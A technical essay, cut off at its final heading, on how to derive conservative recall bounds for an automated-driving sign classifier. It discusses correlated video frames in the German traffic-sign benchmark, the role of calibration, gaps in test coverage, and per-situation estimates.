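A sample size of 19,439 is manageable only if the samples are independent. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second collects that many in 13 minutes, but 13 minutes of driving would not be convincing proof of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

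### How many construction signs are in the test?

The German benchmark also consists of video frames. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe making it from about ten hours of driving. The car filmed each sign between about 5 and 250 times, depending on its speed. They call the images of one physical sign a track. They discarded tracks with fewer than 30 images and took 30 evenly spaced images from each of the others, because consecutive images from a slow car are nearly identical. The official documentation, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset*, also states that each training track holds 30 images of a single sign and that each sign occurs only once in the dataset.

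Neither source gives the number of construction signs in the test set, but it is easy to work out. Stallkamp and colleagues applied the rule of 30 before they divided the data, and they kept all the images of a sign in the same part. The full test set of 12,630 images therefore shows 421 signs, and the 480 images of construction signs show 16. (The 1,500 training images show another 50. Herd and Burton give the size of their training set as 51,840, which is the whole dataset including the test images, but their count of 1,500 matches the training part alone, so this is probably a slip.)

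Keeping all images of a sign in one part avoids the serious error of testing the classifier on signs it saw in training. But the 30 images of each test sign are successive views of one object, so they are not independent. They do differ in size, sharpness and angle, which is why 30 were kept instead of one. The 480 images therefore provide more information than 16 independent images would, but less than 480 would.

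### Effective sample size

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the classifier's results for two images of the same sign are related. If ρ is 0, missing one image doesn't change the probability of missing another, and if ρ is 1, the classifier either recognises all the images of a sign or misses them all.

Let v = p × (1 − p) be the variance of a single result, and let each sign have m images. The variance of the number of successes on one sign is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ × v:

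m × v + m × (m − 1) × ρ × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n images in total there are n/m signs, and these are independent. Adding up their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured recall:

(v / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent images would give v / n. The test is therefore as informative as one with

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. For n = 480 and m = 30, even a small correlation has a large effect. The last column below is the one-sided 95% bound for a test of the effective size with the same measured recall of 97.9%. It is an approximation, since it involves fractions of a miss.

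| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 96.5% |
| 0.05 | 196 | about 95% |
| 0.1 | 123 | about 94% |
| 0.3 | 49 | about 91% |
| 0.5 | 31 | about 87% |

A correlation of 0.1 is enough to lower the recall to 94%. Herd and Burton reached that figure only after accounting for their doubts about calibration.

The actual correlation depends on how the ten misses were spread across the signs. If each miss was on a different sign, the data contain no evidence of correlation, and 96.5% is about right. If all ten were images of the same sign, ρ is about 0.3 and the bound is about 91%. Herd and Burton do not report how the misses were spread. To find out, someone would have to sort the 480 images back into 16 signs by eye, because the benchmark's makers shuffled the test images and removed the track information so that nobody could guess an image's class from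 its neighbours.

### Sixteen out of sixteen

The highway pilot only has to recognise each sign in time, so it may be more natural to count signs than images. Suppose it recognised all 16 signs in the test in time, and the ten misses were stray frames that a tracker would have smoothed over. The zero-miss rule then applies with n = 16 and gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/16) = 83%. The uniform prior gives 84%.

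This is a weak result for a perfect score because the sample has only 16 signs. If the classifier could not recognize one construction sign in six, perhaps those of an older design, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The 480 images can't rule this out, because thirty pictures of a sign with the new design don't test the classifier on the old one. If the classifier had failed on one of the 16 signs, the bound would be 74%.

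The 83% is a bound on the share of signs that the system recognises at some point during the approach, and the 96.5% is a bound on the share of images that the classifier labels correctly, so one does not correct the other. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a recall of 95% per frame can go with any recall per sign from 95% to almost 100%, as the three detectors with ten frames each showed. Whoever writes the safety case has to decide which of the two it needs before counting anything. To support 99% recall per sign, the test would need 299 different construction signs, or 8,970 images at 30 per sign, without a single failure.

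### Do misses really cluster?

There is plenty of evidence that errors cluster, but hardly any of it includes a measured ρ. The best evidence for this benchmark is a remark by Stallkamp and colleagues about the most accurate program in their competition, a committee of neural networks that labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly. More than 15% of its roughly 68 errors came from one right-of-way sign. Overexposure had almost erased the yellow centre in half of the sign's images.

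This is enough for a rough estimate. With q as the overall miss rate, the correlation is

ρ = (chance that two random images of the same sign are both misses − q²) / (q × (1 − q))

If the committee missed between 11 and 15 images of the right-of-way sign, that sign alone, out of 421, produces a correlation of 0.05 to 0.1. Any clustering on the other signs would raise the correlation. This estimate is for a different model and all 43 classes, so it doesn't carry over directly to Herd and Burton's construction signs. But it makes a correlation of zero hard to believe and suggests that a bound of 94% to 95% is a more realistic starting point than 96.5%.

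*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) also describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated. In one example from the KITTI driving recordings, a lidar detector misses a distant car for three frames in a row, probably because black surfaces absorb the laser light. If the tracker treats each miss as an independent 5% event, its calculated probability that the car is still there falls from 99.9% to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability is 87.5%, and the car was still there.

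They then tested a tracker with and without this allowance on ten KITTI scenes, which contain 281 vehicles and 8,307 annotations, again about 30 per vehicle. Allowing for persistent misses raised the tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. Allowing for persistent false detections raised it much more, from 81.4 to 86.6 and from 60.6 to 74.7. Misses may still be dependent despite the small gain, because the tracker already accounted separately for objects hidden behind others, which is one of the main reasons misses persist. The larger gain for false detections suggests that a lower bound on precision needs at least as much care as one on recall.

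### Choosing the unit of evidence

Without a reliable ρ, the safest course is to count only the items that are clearly separate. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq et al., 2026) calculates its main results per recording instead of per frame, to avoid inflating the effective sample size. It uses individual frames to study how a model's confidence relates to its correctness, but presents those correlations only as descriptions. A lidar study also counted driving sequences instead of frames. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll et al., 2017) designs tests that account for dependent failures, and notes that engineers had no standard procedure for demonstrating how reliably a vehicle's sensors perceive their surroundings. A Bayesian assessor can also include doubt about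 independence in the calculation.

Even separate signs may not be fully independent. The 16 construction signs could come from two or three roadworks, put up by the same contractor and filmed on the same afternoon. In that case, there would be fewer than 16 independent units. The published description is not detailed enough to tell whether this is so.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not need to know how dependent the frames are. When arguing that a car is safe, they assume the worst case, in which a system that fails on an object in one frame fails on it in every frame. The chance of missing the object altogether is then no lower than the chance of missing it in the best single frame, so looking many times doesn't reduce it. When arguing that a car is unsafe, they treat the frames as independent, which is the most favourable assumption they consider plausible. If the car still fails to meet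 the target, an overcautious analysis can't be the reason.

For the sign classifier, more frames of the same signs add little information. With 16 signs and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 16 / 0.1 = 160, however many times the camera films each sign. One image each of 480 different signs, chosen at random from those on the road, would give an effective sample size of 480, and with ten misses the bound would be 96.5%.

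## What does calibration add to the estimate?

Herd and Burton reduced the recall a second time, from 95.6% to 94%, because of the classifier's calibration. Calibration is how well the classifier's confidence in each label, a number between 0 and 1, matches how often it is right. This matters to anyone who uses the confidences, but it is not a reason to lower a recall that testers obtained by counting.

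### Confidence and frequency

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives an example of calibration. If a classifier has a confidence of 0.7 on each of ten images and labels seven of them correctly, it is perfectly calibrated on those images. It would be overconfident with five correct and underconfident with nine. Calibration can't be measured on a single image, because the classifier's label is either right or wrong.

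Confidences rarely coincide exactly, so testers sort the images into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins k of (n_k / n) × |y_k − c_k|

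Here n_k is the number of images in bin k, n is the total, c_k is the mean confidence and y_k is the share of correct answers. The same formula works for the probability of one particular class, with y_k as the share of images that belong to it. Suppose a classifier gives 100 images one of two probabilities of showing a construction sign:

| Stated probability | Images | Real construction signs | Real share |
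|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 4 | 0.1 |

The stated probability is 0.1 too high in both groups, so the ECE is 0.1.

A model can have a low ECE and still be miscalibrated. Overconfidence on wet roads and underconfidence on dry ones cancel out if the images fall in the same bin. Errors can also cancel between classes if testers look only at the confidence in the chosen label, as they usually do. Lane lists 82 calibration metrics, many of them intended to fix such defects.

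### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

BS = (1/n) × sum over images i of (f_i − o_i)²

In the example, each of the 48 real signs in the first group contributes 0.01 and each of the 12 other images contributes 0.81. With the second group, the total is 14.2, and the Brier score is 0.142. A decomposition from 1973, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) restates, splits the score into three parts:

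BS = sum of (n_k / n) × (c_k − y_k)² − sum of (n_k / n) × (y_k − y)² + y × (1 − y)

Here y without an index is the overall share of construction signs, 0.52. The first part measures calibration and is 0.01 in the example. The second, called resolution, measures how well the classifier separates signs from other images, and is 0.1176. The third depends only on the data and is 0.2496. Together they give 0.01 − 0.1176 + 0.2496 = 0.142. (The split is exact only if all images in a bin have the same stated probability.)

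A program that gave every image a probability of 0.52 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would have no resolution and its Brier score would be 0.2496, so the miscalibrated classifier has the better score. Like accuracy, the Brier score also looks good when the event is rare. On Herd and Burton's full test set, a program that gave every image a zero probability of containing a construction sign would score 480 / 12,639 = 0.038.

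*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows the same effect with simulated patients. About 7% of people in the underlying data had osteoporosis. A model that predicted each patient's true risk had a median Brier score of 0.054, and one that overstated the risk by 0.1 scored 0.064. A model that predicted each person's true probability of smoking, which is far more common than osteoporosis, scored 0.168. Hoessly therefore recommends checking calibration separately, for example with a calibration curve.

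### Missed objects have no confidence

A classifier gives a confidence for every image it receives. An object detector gives one only for the boxes it reports, so a pedestrian it misses has no confidence. Lane explains that calibration metrics for detectors therefore replace accuracy with precision. They measure whether, for example, 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 match a real object. A match usually requires the reported box and the object's true box to overlap by at least half of their combined area. A detector could miss half of all pedestrians and still be perfectly calibrated in this sense.

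More detailed metrics have the same limitation. Detection-ECE also sorts boxes by position and size. Calibration measured this way tends to be worse at the edges of the image, but even five bins for each of the metric's five properties make 3,125 bins to fill. Localisation-aware ECE also accounts for how well each box fits the object.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) point out that a developer can improve such scores by discarding nearly all predictions. They studied detectors that output hundreds of boxes per image. Training pushes these detectors to give one box per object a calibrated confidence and the rest a confidence near zero, but in operation nobody can tell for certain which box is which. Their alternative, object-level calibration error, averages over real objects instead of boxes, so missed objects count as errors.

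A vehicle also needs to know how likely it is that a stretch of road without detections is really empty. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, tried to derive this probability from the scores of two standard detectors and got an ECE of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Those scores were never meant for this purpose. Their own model learns a density λ of object centres across the image and calculates

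probability that region A contains no object centre = exp(−(integral of λ over A))

On street scenes, the model's ECE for small regions was between 0.002 and 0.003. Under the stricter condition that no part of an object's box overlaps the region, it was between 0.07 and 0.11. The model was less accurate at ordinary detection than the two standard detectors, with a mean average precision of 49% to 55%, compared with their 57% and 59%.

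### Does poor calibration distort recall?

The counts of true positives and false negatives are wrong only if the labels or the tally are wrong, and calibration affects neither. If poor calibration caused the classifier to miss signs, those signs would already be among the ten misses. Herd and Burton argue instead that bad calibration may lead to misclassifications and so to incorrect counts, which "may thus bias recall", and Fraunhofer IKS repeats the argument.

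Recalibrating a classifier can change its confidence without changing its accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and a constant of 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier gives every image the same label as before and still recognises 470 of 480 signs.

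The same is true of a detector with a confidence threshold, provided that engineers adjust the threshold to match the recalibrated confidences. If they leave it at 0.5, recall may change, but they then have a different detector, whose misses they can also count.

A better argument for a reduction is that overconfidence may be a symptom of a network that has memorised its training images and will do worse on the road than in the test. Justifying a reduction on these grounds would require evidence that poorly calibrated classifiers lose more recall between test and road than well-calibrated ones, and Herd and Burton present none. Calibration can also improve without an improvement in performance. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, cite an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration reduced a detector's calibration error on foggy street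 scenes from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made its boxes less accurate.

The score behind the reduction is also a poor measure of calibration. Herd and Burton calculated a Brier score of 0.004 from only the 480 images of construction signs, because only those images affect recall. The outcome is 1 for all of them, so the score measures only how close the stated probabilities are to 100%. A program that answered "construction sign, 100%" to every image would get a perfect score of 0. Good calibration can also worsen the score. If seven out of ten images with a stated probability of 0.7 show construction signs, the calculation leaves out the other three and counts a squared error of 0.09 for each of the seven.

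The published figure also doesn't fit their definition of f as the probability of the construction-sign class. A classifier that picks the most probable class can miss a construction sign only if this probability is at most 0.5, so each miss adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. Ten misses add at least 2.5, but the published sum is 2.148. They may have used the confidence in whichever class the classifier chose instead.

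Calibration therefore gives no reason to lower a recall measured by counting, whatever rule is used to convert the Brier score into a deduction. It does matter when a performance claim depends on the model's confidence values.

### Choosing a threshold

Taylor and colleagues derive the best confidence threshold for reporting a box from λ, which here stands for the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box contains a real object with probability p, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average. Dropping it costs p misses, each worth λ false alarms. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when

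p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

For λ = 10, the rule keeps a box if p, the estimated probability that it contains a real object, is above 9.1%. This is optimal only if p is calibrated. Taylor and colleagues left an existing detector unchanged and trained a second model to estimate p from its outputs, using 21,831 labelled driving images. On other images from the same collection, the expected calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. But on photographs of real fog from another dataset, 17% of the boxes with p near 9.1% contained real objects. The estimates were too low, so the rule would discard boxes that it should keep.

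A detector's confidence can also change when the scene doesn't. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that, in detectors that find whatever a text prompt describes, the same object may get a confidence of 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would detect the object only under the first prompt.

If the team measured recall at the threshold it will use, there is nothing to deduct, because the test already counts the signs that a bad threshold loses. A lower value is justified if the team calculated the threshold from the confidences and never tested it on labelled images. The evidence needed is then a reliability diagram for the region around the threshold, under the conditions of use, together with the share of real objects that fall just below it. An ECE over all boxes says little about this, because most candidate boxes have confidences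 near zero. (Carrying a tested threshold over to new conditions is a problem of gaps in the test data.)

### Estimating performance without labels

Nobody labels most of the images that vehicles record on the road. If the confidences are calibrated, they can replace the labels. Taylor and colleagues add up 1 − p over the boxes a detector keeps, where p is the confidence of each box. The sum is the expected number of false alarms. For 1,000 boxes with an average p of 0.96, it is 40.

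Estimating a classifier's recall also requires the images it rejected. Suppose the sign classifier processes 10,000 images from the road. It labels 500 of them as construction signs, with an average probability of 0.96, and gives the other 9,500 an average probability of 0.001.

| Real share of construction signs among the rejected images | Signs found | Signs missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as stated | 480 | 9.5 | 98.1% |
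| 0.3% | 480 | 28.5 | 94.4% |

In the second row, the stated probability for the rejected images is wrong by only 0.2 percentage points. The ECE would be about 0.002, which most people would consider excellent, but the estimated recall is almost four points too high. Here calibration would justify lowering the recall estimate from 98% to 94%. To check whether it does, the team could label a random sample of the rejected images. If 2,995 independent images contained no construction signs, the team could conclude by the zero-miss rule, with 95% confidence, that the real share of rejected images with a sign is at most 0.1%.

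This works less well for a detector. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a confidence threshold of 0.001, so no sum over boxes can include them. Finding these objects requires labelled images. If the recall estimated from the boxes is 95% but 11% of all objects have no box, the real recall is about 85%.

Calibration is also least reliable where labels are most likely to be missing. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar surroundings, notes that calibration is often poor there and calibration error can vary with the class, object size and image region. Standard recalibration methods require labelled data from the same conditions. Without such data, a recall estimated from confidence scores has no defensible lower bound.

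Confidences can still help decide which images to label. Park and colleagues compare the confidences of the boxes they keep with those of the boxes they discard. The difference correlates strongly with the detector's reliability on an image, so people could first check the images where the difference is small.

### Passing confidences to other components

A tracker or planner may ignore detections with low confidence or give them less weight. Suppose the highway pilot acts on a construction sign only if the confidence is at least 80%, and 14 of the 470 recognised signs fall below that. The pilot then responds to 456 of 480 signs, or 95%. This is a good reason to report a lower value, and the evidence for it comes from counting signs after the planner instead of after the classifier.

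Counting is harder when a component combines confidences from several sensors. Its designers may have treated a camera's 0.9 as a 90% probability of being correct. If the reliability diagram shows that these detections are correct only 70% of the time in fog, the designers can rerun recorded drives with corrected confidences and deduct the share of objects that the vehicle no longer responds to in time.

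### A calibrated forecast of safety

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, calibrate a probability that is more relevant to a safety case. Their predictors use recent camera images to estimate the chance that a vehicle will be safe a given number of frames later. Some predictors estimate this chance directly, while others first forecast the camera images and then assess whether the forecast scene is safe. The researchers tested them on a simulated racing car that must stay on its track, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small real car that must keep to its lane.

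The researchers recalibrated each predictor with whichever of several standard methods gave the lowest ECE on held-out data. The ECE of a direct predictor looking 60 frames ahead on the racing car fell from 0.072 to 0.008. Another direct predictor, on the small real car, barely improved, from 0.210 to 0.197. Some of the published results are inconsistent. ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score on the same data, but one uncalibrated predictor for the pole has an ECE of 0.135 and a Brier score of 0.0022, whose square root is 0.047.

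They then calculated an error bound with conformal prediction, a method that turns the errors observed on past samples into a limit for the next one:

1. Divide the validation samples into bins of equal size.
2. Draw many random resamples from each bin, with replacement.
3. For each resample, calculate the difference between the mean predicted chance of safety and the share of cases that really were safe.
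4. Choose a bound c that is at least as large as about 95% of these differences.

The predictor then reports its estimate plus or minus c. On average, c was 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the pole and 0.063 for the small car. On separate test data, the bounds contained the actual errors in 96% to 99% of cases. For the racing car, a forecast of 95% would therefore support a conservative value of about 86%.

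That value applies to the average over a bin, not to a single forecast. The guarantee also holds only relative to the fixed set of validation samples. Larger resamples would make c smaller without adding evidence, so c does not fully account for a small validation set. Each bin's c is also fixed in advance, so it does not adapt to new conditions. An overconfident forecast in an unfamiliar situation can land in a bin with a narrow interval, although Mao and colleagues expect the intervals to widen in such situations.

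The component of their system that judges whether a racing scene is safe had an F1 score of 99.6% on normal images but only 63.9% on 500 strongly altered ones, where it also rated 53% of the unsafe scenes as safe. They then adjusted it during operation, without labels, to give confident and consistent answers across several modified copies of each image. This raised the F1 score to 81.7% and cut the share of unsafe scenes rated safe to 7%. They did not report the calibration error on the altered images, and training a network to be more confident could easily make its calibration worse.

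## How should gaps in the test data lower the estimate?

The 480 test images support a recall estimate only for conditions like those in the images. If no image shows a construction sign in fog, no calculation on these images can estimate recall in fog. The most cautious assumption is that the classifier misses every sign in the untested conditions. The deduction then depends on how many signs vehicles will encounter in those conditions, which the usual measures of dataset coverage do not count.

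### Counting combinations

Take a small ODD with three conditions. The weather can be clear, rainy or foggy, the light can be day or night, and the road can be open or lined with trees. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 situations. The number of situations multiplies with every added condition, so testers often settle for pairs. A pair fixes two of the conditions, such as fog at night, and leaves the third open. Here there are

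3 × 2 (weather and light) + 3 × 2 (weather and road) + 2 × 2 (light and road) = 16 pairs

and

pairwise coverage = (pairs that appear in at least one test image) / (all possible pairs)

More generally, t-wise coverage counts combinations of t conditions. Testers hope that most failures depend on only a few conditions at once, so that a failure in fog at night, for example, will show up with or without trees.

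Each image covers three pairs, and six images are enough to cover all 16: a clear day with trees, a clear night on an open road, rain by day on an open road, rain at night with trees, fog by day with trees, and fog at night on an open road. In a larger ODD, covering every pair takes a smaller share of the situations. The seven conditions in Herd and Burton's example make 960 situations but only 756 triples and 167 pairs. Twenty well-chosen images, or 2% of the situations, can cover all 167 pairs.

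High coverage is easy to reach because, as Sahu and Carlan point out, a single image is enough to cover a combination of conditions. Coverage also depends on which conditions are listed. Sahu and Carlan measured pairwise coverage for a program that marks railway track in images from trains and trams. The images contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. They showed sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but no fog, and because fog was not among the labels, its absence did not lower the score. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the program's mean intersection over union, which measures how well the marked areas overlap the true ones, fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

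Pairwise coverage also ignores how often a combination occurs. Suppose 80% of the construction signs in the small ODD are in clear weather, 17% in rain and 3% in fog. Vehicles meet 75% of the signs by day, 70% of the signs are on open road, and the three conditions are independent. Two test sets with six situations each compare as follows.

| Situations in the test set | Pairs covered | Situations covered | Signs on the road covered |
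|---|---|---|---|
| The six listed above | 16 of 16 | 6 of 12 | 43% |
| The six most common | 11 of 16 | 6 of 12 | 93% |

The first set has perfect pairwise coverage but leaves out open roads in clear daylight, where 42% of the signs stand. The second set covers most of the signs but contains no fog. Software that looks for missing combinations may suggest images that hardly matter on the road. Sahu and Carlan give the example of sunny weather with snow and a rainbow, and recommend filtering suggestions by how likely each combination is.

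Some coverage measures count patterns of activity inside the network instead of conditions on the road. Sahu and Carlan tested a stop-sign classifier on synthetic images created to produce the patterns missing from its earlier tests, and it missed 98.3% of the signs. Nobody knows how often a vehicle would encounter such images, so this result can't be converted into a deduction from recall. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues more generally that even 100% coverage leaves the probability of a crash unknown, because coverage describes which inputs the testers tried, not how safe the system is.

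### A bound based on exposure

Let c be the share of all construction signs that vehicles will meet in conditions represented in the test. The true recall is then a weighted average:

true recall = c × (recall in tested conditions) + (1 − c) × (recall in untested conditions)

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split accuracy in the same way. If the recall in tested conditions is at least L, the first term is at least c × L. The second term cannot be negative, so

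true recall ≥ c × L

This holds however badly the classifier performs elsewhere. For the sign classifier, with L = 96.5% from 480 independent images, the bound falls quickly:

| Share of signs in tested conditions (c) | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96.5% |
| 99% | 95.5% |
| 98% | 94.6% |
| 95% | 91.7% |
| 90% | about 87% |

A gap of 2.6% is enough to lower the value to 94%, even without a deduction for calibration. The bound can't exceed c, even after a perfect test, so a team that wants to claim 99% recall must show that at least 99% of the signs stand in conditions it has tested.

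The share c is a share of signs, not of hours or kilometres driven. If a quarter of all driving but half of all roadworks take place at night, a test without night images has a gap of 50%. Both c and L are usually estimates, so their chances of being wrong add up, as they did for the two claims in Vaicenavicius and colleagues' argument. If each bound has 97.5% confidence, their product has at least 95% confidence.

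L must also hold for the mix of conditions on the road, which the test may not match. The remedy is to calculate a bound for each situation and weight it by exposure:

true recall ≥ c₁ × L₁ + c₂ × L₂ + … + cₖ × Lₖ

Here cᵢ is the share of signs in situation i, and untested situations contribute nothing. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar weighting for classifiers. It takes the probability of each kind of input from an operational profile, a description of how people will use the system, and combines it with evidence on how the classifier responds to small changes in its inputs.

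A classifier that works in rain will probably recognise some signs in snow, so assuming zero recall in the untested conditions may be too pessimistic. If a team has evidence from the untested condition itself that justifies a minimum recall F, it can add (1 − c) × F to the bound. Without such evidence, zero is the only safe assumption. In the experiment with artificial snow on the German benchmark, the classifier still recognised 67.4% of stop signs. If the same figure held for construction signs, and snow were the only gap, a coverage c of 95% would give a bound of 95.0% instead of 91.7%. But artificial snow may be easier than real snow, and a figure for snow does not justify any minimum for fog.

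### Estimating the share of situations nobody has seen

The bound requires a value for c, and the difficulty is that the untested situations include some that never occurred while the team was collecting data. Good–Turing estimation, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and to Alan Turing, makes it possible to estimate their total probability from the situations that did occur. Let n be the number of independent observations and f₁ the number of situations that occurred exactly once. Then

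probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen situation ≈ f₁ / n

This works because an observation removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next sign on the road. Its situation is missing from the remaining observations only if it occurred exactly once, which is true for f₁ of the n observations. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) explains that the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample with one observation fewer, so its bias is small, at most about 2/n. Its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

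Suppose a team photographs 480 different construction signs, chosen at random from those on the road. They fall into 60 situations, of which 12 occur once and nine occur twice. The estimated unseen share is 12/480 = 2.5%, so c is about 97.5%. A conservative value also has to allow for the error in this estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) gives a variance for it, in a version of the problem where the sample size is itself random. With f₂ as the number of situations that occurred twice,

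standard error ≈ √(f₁ + 2 × f₂) / n = √30 / 480 = 1.1%

With a normal approximation, which is rough for counts this small, the unseen share is at most 4.7% with 97.5% confidence. Multiplying the remaining 95.3% by 96.2%, the lower bound on recall at the same confidence level, gives 91.6%.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) collects inequalities that avoid the approximation and hold for any distribution of situations, but they are much looser. With 480 signs and 97.5% confidence, they limit the unseen share only to about 26%, and the bound on recall drops to about 72%.

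All of these methods assume that the observations are independent random draws from operation, but few test sets meet this assumption. Engineers raise f₁ if they deliberately collect one example of every rare situation, and lower it if they remove isolated examples. The German benchmark is an extreme case because its makers kept 30 images of each sign. If each image counts as an observation, hardly any situation can occur exactly once, so the estimated unseen share is close to zero. If each of the 16 signs in the test counts as one observation instead, and six of them were the only sign in their situation, the estimate is 6/16, or 38%.

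The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the ODD. Treating the whole ODD as one situation makes the unseen share zero. If every photograph counts as its own situation, the share is 100%. Pal and colleagues examined sensor data from people wearing motion sensors. Distinguishing only the activity gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78, with fewer examples in each. With a still finer division, about 95% of the recordings belonged to states with fewer than five examples. (They calculated this share from the observed frequencies, which assign no probability to a state that never occurred, so it is not a Good–Turing estimate.)

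A sensible division splits the test data into situations narrow enough for recall to be roughly constant within each, but broad enough that each contains data. It can't separate conditions that the labels don't record. If the labels describe only weather, light and road, a new design of construction sign seen on a clear day falls into the same situation as an ordinary sign.

After fixing the list of tested situations, the team can check c more directly by taking a fresh random sample of signs from the road and counting how many fall outside the list. This doesn't require running the classifier. If 299 independent signs all fall within the tested situations, the zero-miss rule gives c ≥ 99% with 95% confidence.

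### A separate recall for each situation

CUBICS, which Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps a recall estimate for each situation and combines them according to how often the situations occur. For a situation with r detected and s missed objects, the Subjective Logic opinion is

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

estimated recall = belief + a × uncertainty

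The base rate a is the recall assumed before any data arrive, here 0.5. If the vehicle's situation is uncertain, each result counts partly towards several situations. With an 80% probability of rain and 20% of dry weather, a miss adds 0.8 to the misses in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather. Herd and colleagues first checked the method in a simulation with eight situations and failure rates they had set. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates converged on the true rates.

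They then trained YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 images of driving in varied weather, and tested it on the 10,000 validation images. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Measured recall | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
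| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% | 25.0% | 0.083 |

Overall recall looks very precise because it is based on 24,650 people, but the detector found only five of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. If those 22 count as independent, the exact 95% lower bound on recall is about 9% and the corresponding upper bound is about 42%, far below the 65% in clear daylight. The detector is clearly weaker in these conditions, although Herd and colleagues treat lack of data as the main problem. More images would narrow the range.

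Combining all the situations gives 65.3% again, because Herd and colleagues weight each one by its frequency in the dataset. But the uncertainty rises about 21-fold, from 0.000081 to 0.00174, because some situations have little data and the frequencies of the situations are themselves estimates. For three other object classes, the increase is between 15-fold and 25-fold.

The effect on a conservative value is much smaller than this suggests. An uncertainty of 0.00174 corresponds to a sample of about 1,150 people (2 / 0.00174). Weighting by situation lowers the one-sided 95% bound by less than two percentage points, from 64.8% for the pooled counts to about 63.0%.

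Using the dataset's frequencies is a bigger problem, since they may differ from those on the road. Only 0.09% of the people in the data appear in fog at dawn or dusk. If the true share were 5%, the overall recall would be 63.2%. Even then, the average would give little sign that the detector misses three out of four people in those conditions, so a vehicle that has to work in fog needs a separate requirement for it.

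### How the prior and the labels affect rare situations

Herd and colleagues tested how the estimates change with a different base rate, wrong weather labels and very small samples. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for clear daylight by only 0.04 percentage points. In fog at dawn or dusk, the same change moved the estimate from 21.7% to 28.3%.

To imitate wrong labels, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the results from clear daylight into other situations. The estimate changed moderately for a situation with plenty of data, such as snow at night, but it changed visibly for fog at dawn or dusk even with few wrong labels. By a quick calculation, if 1% of the people from clear daylight, 42 in all, carried the wrong label, the estimated recall in fog would double from 25% to about 50%. By the paper's formula, any additional result reduces the uncertainty, although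 Herd and colleagues report that it grows as more wrong labels enter. These 42 results would lower it from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate would be too high and its uncertainty too low.

Their smallest sample was a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. The measured recall is therefore 0%, and CUBICS raises it to 33%. Herd and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one miss doesn't prove that the detector never finds trucks in fog. But 33% is only reasonable as a best guess, not as a conservative value, because it comes almost entirely from the assumed base rate of 0.5. The base rate also raises the recall for people, where the detector found five out of 22, from 22.7% to 25%. For a situation without any data, the CUBICS estimate is 50%, whereas the c × L bound uses zero.

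Reporting the lower end of the distribution instead of its mean largely avoids this. For the missed truck, the distribution is Beta(1, 2), and its 5% quantile is 2.5%. Herd and colleagues warn that the overall estimate does not account for situations that nobody has encountered or thought of.

### Looking for dangerous gaps first

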